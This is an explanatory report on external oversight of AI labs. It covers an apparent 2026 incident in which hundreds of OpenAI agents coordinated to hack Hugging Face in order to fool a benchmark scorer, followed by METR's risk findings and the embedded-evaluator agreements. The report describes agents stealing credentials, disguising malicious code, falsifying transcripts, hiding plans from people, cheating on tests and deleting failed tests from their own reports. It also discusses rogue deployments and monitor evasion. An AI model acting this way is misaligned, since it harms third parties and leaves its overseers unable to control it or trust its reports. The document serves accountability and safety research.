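This candid admission concerns something harder to spot than a redaction. A report can mark where a company removed a number, but a sentence the evaluators softened looks like any other. Bak-Coleman had worried that evaluators might soften their reports to be invited back. METR and Redwood describe a less selfish motive, wanting some evaluator, not necessarily themselves, to be invited back, but it could affect the text in much the same way. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told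 Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The two reports of August 26 are also less independent than they look. OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings when it wrote its own report. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

### What they found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed one or two agents were responsible.

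Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which is publicly available. Outside testing before a release might therefore never have covered the model that did most of the damage.

Cooperation spread quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The investigators later looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and found that more than 90% soon joined the attack.

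The investigation also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. In late July Fortune (2026) reported, as most people then believed, that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce them days before the attack. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got each answer. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about this scorer so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on July 9 and received full marks.

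This correction is probably right, but the evidence for it is less clear than the headlines suggest. The investigators had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned information about the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most mentioned both. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these judgments carefully.

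What to fix depends on the agents' motive. A company that believed the original story might have guarded its answers better, which would have done nothing about agents that already had them. METR's account suggests that the test needed fixing. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

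### Decisions that nobody at OpenAI made

OpenAI did not instruct any agent to attack Hugging Face. The agents developed the plan in messages as they asked for help, reported discoveries and gave one another jobs. One agent wrote about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Its only authority over the others was their willingness to do what it asked. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this willingness might come from training, since the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators had no mandate to find out.

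An auditor who read one transcript at a time could badly misjudge an agent in such a group. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something away), and the email was never sent. Somebody reading only that exchange would think the objector unusually scrupulous, but it appears to be the same agent that found the way into Hugging Face.

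A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent raised the idea of telling a person, and none of those agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting the problem wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to report it. A few warned the other agents on the message board instead, as if those agents were the proper authority. The investigators did not test whether an obvious way to contact a human would have changed the agents' behavior.

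People at OpenAI could have read the messages, which were in plain if compressed English. But the company traced the attack to its own agents only after it was over, so presumably nobody was following the board as the agents wrote on it. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR and Redwood think OpenAI's filters for hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had turned those filters off for the test, as testers of hacking ability often do, and the investigation did not cover the question. So nobody outside the company has checked its claim about its safeguards, which is the claim its customers have most reason to care about.

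### Too much for people to read

METR says the transcripts are often many millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. If the average transcript was three million tokens long, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2.9 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly a century to read them all.

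The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check properly. They also made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

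More troubling, the reading agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. One model's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second model review the summary, and its review suggested that the summary might have made the agent look worse than it was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

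GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that they could not rule out that it misled them. They also acknowledge that reading about agents working together against instructions might have made it more likely to do the same. They saw no case of it lying but doubt they would have noticed one. Another company's model might have been a better choice, but METR does not say whether the terms allowed one. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so even a complete log is weak evidence until something the agents could not alter confirms it.

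The messages were more manageable. The board held about 63,000, excluding files, and they were mostly a line or two long. At ten seconds each, one person could read them all in 175 hours, or a little over a month of full-time work. Many made little sense without the transcripts behind them, but a human reader could at least have chosen which transcripts to open, rather than rely on a model to choose. The investigators were also lucky that the agents mainly used one board. If the agents had communicated through thousands of separate channels, nobody could have reconstructed the scheme in this way. They did use some other channels, but the investigators believe these carried only a small share of the traffic.

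### What remained unknown, and the critics

The investigators could not say whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. The agreement covered none of these questions. They also could not experiment on the main model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it prevents anyone from rerunning the model to find out what triggers the behavior. Encryption doesn't destroy the model, so OpenAI could presumably restore it for a controlled experiment.

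The most serious gap is the week after July 13. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting copies of themselves on OpenAI's computers, or having copied their own weights out of the company, though he doubted that they had. Cotra wrote on her blog that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside a company. OpenAI kept the events that would best test that estimate out of scope.

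As soon as the report came out, some readers objected in online discussions that three people were far too few, and that it made no sense to investigate only the days around one attack when agents had been misbehaving since May. Others refused to call the work independent, because OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and computing, and edited the result, and could decline to invite anyone next time. They argued that the company had gained a reputation for openness to scrutiny while giving up little. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, by law if companies would not volunteer it.

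Another critic thought that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that agents had been coordinating before July 7 and that they would be shown almost nothing from that period. Threatening to resign might have worked, because OpenAI had already announced their involvement and a public resignation would have embarrassed the company.

The investigators had already defended the arrangement in the report, writing that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable and set a good precedent. They noted that OpenAI had invited them back twice, given them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let nine of its researchers talk to them at some length during a busy time. The results support them, because without their work people would probably still believe that the agents had wanted the answers. But the critics are right that OpenAI could have ended the arrangement after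 the first visit, when the investigators had about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually saw, and left them to publish a much weaker report or none at all.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

METR had described what a fuller investigation would need in a post on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to investigate the worst cases in depth, with outside researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR had some reason to think such cases were common, because *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 at the four companies it covered.

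The post distinguishes what the agents did from what caused it. An investigation of causes would examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove it. The inquiry at OpenAI was narrower. The Decoder reports that METR expected an investigation of causes to take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

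| Access METR asked for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for July 7 to 13; a single transcript from before July 6 |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Retrain a model without some of the data, to see whether the behavior disappears | None |

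The missing items are the ones that would have shown a cause. For example, if OpenAI's agents had often passed one another messages during training and scored better as a result, training might have taught them to look for a message board. The training records could show how often this had happened. Retraining could then test whether it mattered, but this might be very expensive for a model of this size, so researchers would probably have to start with smaller ones.

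Such access would also expose a developer's most valuable secrets, because records of what a company rewards in training come close to instructions for building its models. A company might reasonably let two or three vetted people search those records in a secure room but refuse to let them take anything away.

### Whether OpenAI should have published the records

If OpenAI had instead put all the messages and transcripts online, other researchers could have classified the agents' motives again with a different developer's model, and any large disagreement would have shown which findings depended on GPT-5.6 Sol. With more than six days, they might have established what the last agents were doing when their runs ended, which METR and Redwood didn't have time to examine. People who design monitoring systems could have used this rare record of real agents conspiring to measure how soon their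 systems would have raised an alarm.

But the board also held stolen credentials, code for breaking into systems, and attack tools that agents had tested and improved over several days. Revoking the credentials would have been simple, but the techniques would have stayed useful to criminals for as long as similar flaws existed elsewhere. Developers train models on text from the internet, so future models might also learn from these transcripts, which contain many examples of agents reasoning about how to get past a check. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to object, because rivals could study or imitate the main model's chains of thought.

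Publishing the records would not have filled the largest gaps either. The board's messages from before July 6 no longer existed, and the records did not cover training or all of the week after July 13. OpenAI would still have decided which files counted as part of the incident, although more people could have noticed what was missing.

A more limited release would have kept much of the benefit. OpenAI could have published a table with the time, author, recipient and type of each message, but not the content. Anyone could then have checked how fast the attack spread and how much of it depended on a few organizers. Several research groups, chosen by somebody other than OpenAI, could have read the full records under an agreement that kept the techniques confidential but let the groups publish their conclusions. Hugging Face would have needed a say in any release, because the agents had copied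 records from its private databases onto the board.

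## METR inside the companies: from a pooled report to employee-level access

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack visited OpenAI with an agreed list of questions and a set end date. Two months after their last visit, six METR employees had office space and company laptops at Anthropic. METR's dealings with the companies during 2026 show what an evaluator gains from greater access. They also show how the debate shifted from what evaluators may see to what they may publish.

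### One report on four companies

METR released its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, after testing internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most risk assessments cover a single model when it is publicly released. METR instead assessed the agents the companies were running internally in February and March. In its progress report, METR argues that this approach is more promising for finding misaligned AI, because an evaluator can repeat it at regular intervals.

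The companies let METR read the models' chains of thought and told it how their staff used and monitored agents. They also disclosed some facts about the models' architecture, from which METR concluded that none of the four companies' best models could reason through a long series of steps without writing them down in its chain of thought. This is reassuring because someone who reads the chain of thought has a good chance of noticing a complicated plan. An evaluator with only black-box access would have had trouble reaching METR's conclusion.

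METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models to write reasoning that looks legible. Because these statements covered only intentional training, a company could make them honestly and still have a problem. Anthropic, for example, had exposed some of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function by mistake.

### What the public got to see

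METR prepared a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public version, but they had no editorial control over it, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts about the project. A company therefore couldn't stop METR from reaching an unfavorable conclusion, but it could keep readers from seeing non-public evidence that would have persuaded them.

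METR attributed some facts to companies by name. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of the report, quotes Google as saying that its staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI as saying that AI assistance was part of its daily research. These statements could make the companies look good, whereas less flattering findings tend to describe them as a group. METR's own summary describes the companies' monitoring systems as being of "variable quality" but doesn't identify which companies had the worst ones. METR was also not aware of any company with strict requirements for human oversight of what agents did.

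Pooling the results probably made the companies more willing to share, since none had to face bad publicity alone. But if one company's monitors caught nine in ten harmful actions and another's caught one in ten, "variable quality" would be an accurate description that left customers and regulators unable to tell which company to worry about. The weaker company could have learned from the private reports that it needed to improve, but nobody outside would have known enough to press it to do so.

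### Forty-four incidents

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Its main finding was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

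The evidence about the agents' ability came partly from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to work out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

The evidence about motive included the 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted, deceived people, or both. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, and another produced a fake screenshot. METR took the incidents from published documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and cheating in its own tests.

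Because of this mixture, the count of 44 is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out in the same period. A company that searches its logs carefully will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a low count could reflect poor searching. The incidents are better evidence of the kinds of things agents do. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

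The cheating also inflates test scores. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of the apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. At that rate, an agent that appeared to succeed in 50 out of 100 runs would have succeeded without cheating in 42.

Seven weeks after METR published the report, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages without permission. The report described the agents of February and March and warned that the danger was growing, so the incident doesn't contradict its findings. But it shows how quickly such an assessment goes out of date, which is a good reason to want evaluators to stay inside the companies.

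### The September promises

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator.

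The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He also admitted that Anthropic's own reports, however long, were not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

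Amodei promised that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he said the company could remove sensitive information but could not redact findings just because they were unfavorable. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Within days OpenAI also said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

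Infobae correctly objects that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, though Amodei doesn't claim it is. He wants evaluators inside the companies so that competitors who agree to slow down can check whether the others are doing so. An evaluator could report that a company had broken such an agreement, but couldn't make it comply.

In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) presented the arrangement as permanent, but at that point it was still a promise. Nobody had yet settled what counted as sensitive information or who would decide.

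### The argument over publication

These questions caused trouble within weeks. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed, according to one person.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the firms learned how its models worked and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators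 disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Both companies' answers are consistent with some of what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators' reports. OpenAI's denial covers only approval of the full text, and a company that can remove any confidential passage can still influence a report without approving the rest.

Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask for this, but it has an unusual effect on evaluators because most of what they learn inside a developer is confidential. If an evaluator discovered that a company's monitors check only a tenth of what its agents do, for example, the finding itself would be confidential. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap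 between findings and confidential information leads to arguments and redactions.

The companies said they wanted control to prevent leaks to rivals. METR (2026) says it guards against leaks by checking new employees' backgrounds and references and giving them live practice in handling awkward questions. It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its output. These precautions don't remove the risk. METR's *Updates* disclose that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

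Giving companies control over evaluators' reports would do little to prevent theft of confidential information or stop an evaluator from taking it to a rival, since neither depends on a report being published. Companies can reasonably ask for good security and limits on whom evaluators work for next, but these risks don't justify a veto over evaluators' conclusions.

### The agreement of October 15

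Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article.

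This is close to the access the evaluators' letter asked for, and it has the same limit. If executives kept a project from their own risk team, METR would probably miss it too, unless someone who worked on the project told METR.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic gave up the right to block them and may remove only narrowly defined categories of information, including customers' data, attorney-client privileged material, and certain details of model architecture. During the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public.

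Withholding customers' data is the easiest of these to defend, since customers never agreed to let METR publish it. Legal privilege is easier to abuse, because a company could have its lawyers investigate an embarrassing incident and then treat their report as privileged. METR could partly address this by describing the incident from the logs without quoting the lawyers, since privilege normally protects communications between lawyers and clients but not the underlying facts.

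Architecture is a harder case because it can matter a great deal for safety. METR's reassuring finding in May depended on the best models having to write out their long reasoning. If a developer built a model that could do this reasoning silently, the public would have a strong interest in knowing, but the developer might call it an architectural secret. METR could perhaps leave out the design and report only that people could no longer follow the model's reasoning.

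When Anthropic does remove something, METR may describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and found the redactions "justified on balance". The agreement also lets METR say that a redaction was unjustified, which would tell readers that someone who had read the passage thought they should see it.

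### Three levels of evaluator

METR's terms are better than other evaluators'. UA.News describes a system with three levels, and METR is so far alone at the top.

| Level | What evaluators get | Who decides on publication | Organisation UA.News names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic has to give permission | SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator, without Anthropic's approval | None |
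| Highest | Access close to an employee's | The evaluator, apart from the limited redactions | METR |

Anthropic has sensible reasons to treat evaluators differently. A report on biological weapons might contain dangerous information, and Anthropic can't know at once whether a new firm will keep secrets. But Anthropic presumably decides which evaluators move to a higher level, so one at the lowest level that wants more access and the freedom to publish has a reason to avoid annoying the company. The pressure to write a gentle report is therefore greatest on organisations that also need permission to publish it.

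The position of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is less clear. Anthropic said in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator, but hadn't yet settled the details of access and reporting. A month later, METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, Faculty may be working inside the company while needing Anthropic's approval for its reports. The term "embedded" describes where an evaluator's staff work, but it would be much more useful for the public to know whether they can publish.

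Faculty's business also differs from METR's. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, evaluators asked that nobody do this work while doing other significant business with the developer. Checking whether Faculty meets that condition would mean looking at what its parent company buys from Anthropic and sells to it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

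### Resident bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic used the same comparison when it announced the agreement with METR.

It describes the daily work fairly well. A supervisor who is always there can see decisions while people are still making them, and learns which employees know what. A company can tidy its files before an annual visit, but hiding problems all year from people who share its offices would be much harder. A resident evaluator can also follow a problem from the first warning to the repair, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do.

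The comparison with bank supervision fails because METR lacks a supervisor's legal authority. A bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the result, or ask for an easier examiner, and supervisors can order it to change its conduct. Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. After the Hugging Face attack, two experts quoted by Common Dreams made a similar complaint about OpenAI. As far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony.

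In one respect METR offers the public more than a bank examiner does, because it can publish what it finds. Bank supervisors generally keep their reports on individual banks confidential, so depositors may not hear of a problem that examiners have known about for months. Publicity is METR's main means of influence. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, METR could say so, and the company would look as if it had something to hide. It would be harder for METR to expose Anthropic if the company left the agreement in place while managers gradually stopped inviting METR to important meetings.

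METR's finances give it some protection from the companies it assesses. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, but it can still withdraw access, which METR couldn't buy elsewhere.

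A law could change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of legislation on frontier AI. An evaluator with a legal right to be inside the company would be much closer to a bank examiner, especially if the company didn't choose the evaluator.

### Whether six people are enough

Security professionals disagreed about the announcement. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, was more sceptical in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of experience. Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents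 and to miss things in the areas they never reach.

He is right that six people can't read everything. On the assumptions used earlier, they would have needed about 16 years to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Those transcripts covered less than a week of activity by some of one company's agents.

But an auditor can find a common problem without reading everything. Suppose managers broke a company rule in 5% of their decisions. A random sample of 59 decisions would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, and six people could study that many closely. To find something that happens once in 10,000 agent runs, they would need the roughly 30,000 runs calculated earlier, and AI would have to do most of the reading. A small team can therefore check fairly well whether a company usually follows its own rules, but it can't rule out rare, serious problems.

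METR will also have help from employees who already know where to look. If Anthropic's staff talk to the six as they would to colleagues, a worried engineer could point them to the right log in an afternoon. But employees need to believe that speaking openly won't hurt their careers, and an announcement isn't enough to convince them.

Six people is also a large increase. Three researchers with six days at OpenAI had at most 18 working days between them, while six people working full time at Anthropic for 220 days a year would have 1,320. Krell's test is whether the team grows as the models become more capable, and METR may struggle to meet it. In January, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at between 21 and 50. Placing six people in each of the four companies it studied for the *Frontier Risk Report* would take 24, about half of the higher figure and more than the lower one. METR has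 hired since then, but it also has other work to do.

### What METR has published since

By late November, METR's *Updates* listed two post-agreement reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The review of the misalignment section is dated October 20, only five days after the announcement, and the review of the automated research section is dated November 5. Neither title mentions the embedded team, and METR had been writing such reviews for a year without employee-level access, so these two are weak evidence that the new access has revealed anything Anthropic had not disclosed. METR also lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, which began before the agreement.

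In its earlier reviews, METR influenced and criticized Anthropic's reports from outside the company. Its October 2025 review led to several revisions of Anthropic's report before publication. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and question framing. METR had also found in its own earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. And it thought Anthropic's argument overlooked ways AI could substantially speed up research.

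So METR could criticize Anthropic in public without employee-level access, but that access should let it replace weak evidence with better evidence. The six could look at what the models had done in a sample of research projects and how much work people still had to do, instead of objecting to a survey. They could also check Anthropic's records of its agents' misbehavior and count the incidents that the company's risk reports left out.

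## OpenAI's four outside assessors and the dismissal of three researchers

A month after its agreement with Anthropic, METR reached a narrower one with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, announces pilot projects with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research and Transluce study whether models deceive people or work against them, and Goodfire analyzes models' internal workings. OpenAI agreed on a separate scope with each organisation. What the public learns will depend on the detailed terms of these agreements and on what OpenAI's employees feel able to tell the assessors. About six weeks before the announcement, the company had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

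### What each assessor will examine

| Assessor | Question | What OpenAI has agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of behavior that monitors flagged |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
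| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to defeat the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under human control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's announcement at length in his newsletter thezvi, lists the four claims they will test:

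- training did not give models an incentive to subvert control;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- people could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research had itself proposed this format in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. One clear counterexample would refute any of the four claims, but four months of clean results could at most show that subversion is rare. Even that would require sampling some tasks that OpenAI's monitors did not flag, because a model that successfully subverts control may well have evaded the monitors.

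METR will study one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, search the records and experiment on checkpoints. This improves on its access during the Hugging Face investigation, when it could neither search the training data nor run the main model. But the study won't cover faults that arose in other runs. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. That proposal aimed to work out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. METR had also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed to a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled what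 it will cover.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). The tests are worth checking separately from the models because a model could pass a deception test that contained only obvious temptations and still deceive people in subtler ways. OpenAI could then mislead readers even by reporting the score truthfully. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

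Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's, though its work may make the models safer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will help debug models during training and that the "primary audience" for their work is OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

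Mowshowitz sees a larger gap in that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had included this among the tasks of embedded evaluators. Such a check would have been timely, because California sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Apollo Research may come across some incidents when it examines internal use, but its task is to find out what the models did. Nobody has been assigned to check whether managers responded as they had promised.

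### The clauses that decide what the public learns

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable before giving anyone access to its models, but a company could also use its power of approval to keep out a known critic. The public could more easily judge whether this had happened if assessors reported how many people OpenAI had rejected, and why.

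The assessors can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These grounds could cover many embarrassing documents. The assessors' main protection is that they can describe what they didn't see. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can similarly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential.

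OpenAI can also ask for redactions. It can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". This clause is very broad, since nearly everything Transluce sees on site will be non-public. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

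Assessors may also publish a finding late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and OpenAI's November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". The practice comes from software security, where researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, so that criminals can't use it first. The delay makes sense for a way round the safeguards on a public chatbot, but less so for a finding that an internal model lies to its supervisors, which a criminal outside the company could rarely exploit.

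Under the agreement's least familiar clause, Apollo Research can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Some check is sensible, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but OpenAI decides whether to confirm criticism of itself. If it declines, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

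How much a reader can infer from OpenAI's refusal to confirm an employee's statement depends on why it refuses. Suppose, with invented figures, that employees make 100 statements and 50 of them reveal a real fault. OpenAI declines to confirm 30 of those 50, and ten of the others because they are wrong or too sensitive. A reader who learned of a refusal would then know there was a 75% chance of a real fault, but not what the fault was. If OpenAI declined to confirm only mistaken statements, a refusal would be no cause for alarm.

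Transluce accepted a stricter limit on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the kind outsiders know least about. It may examine at least one of these models but can't publish any results about them. The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and which Transluce describes as an independent oversight body. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee, and if that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

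### If an engineer reports a fault

In a hypothetical case, an engineer notices in early January that a model OpenAI uses only internally has been deleting failed tests from its reports on the next model, which it is helping to train. She decides to tell an assessor.

Suppose she goes to Apollo Research first. Unless OpenAI has approved her as a contact, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with her, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Her employer may then know that she wants to report something before Apollo knows what it is.

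If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo Research asks for the logs. With them, it can establish the fault independently, without attestation. OpenAI may still ask it to redact the details, leaving readers with the finding but not the evidence. If OpenAI withholds the logs for security reasons, Apollo Research has only the engineer's account and must ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can report the refusal but not what the engineer said. It plans to cover internal use in the second of its two reports, so the public probably wouldn't learn even of the refusal until spring.

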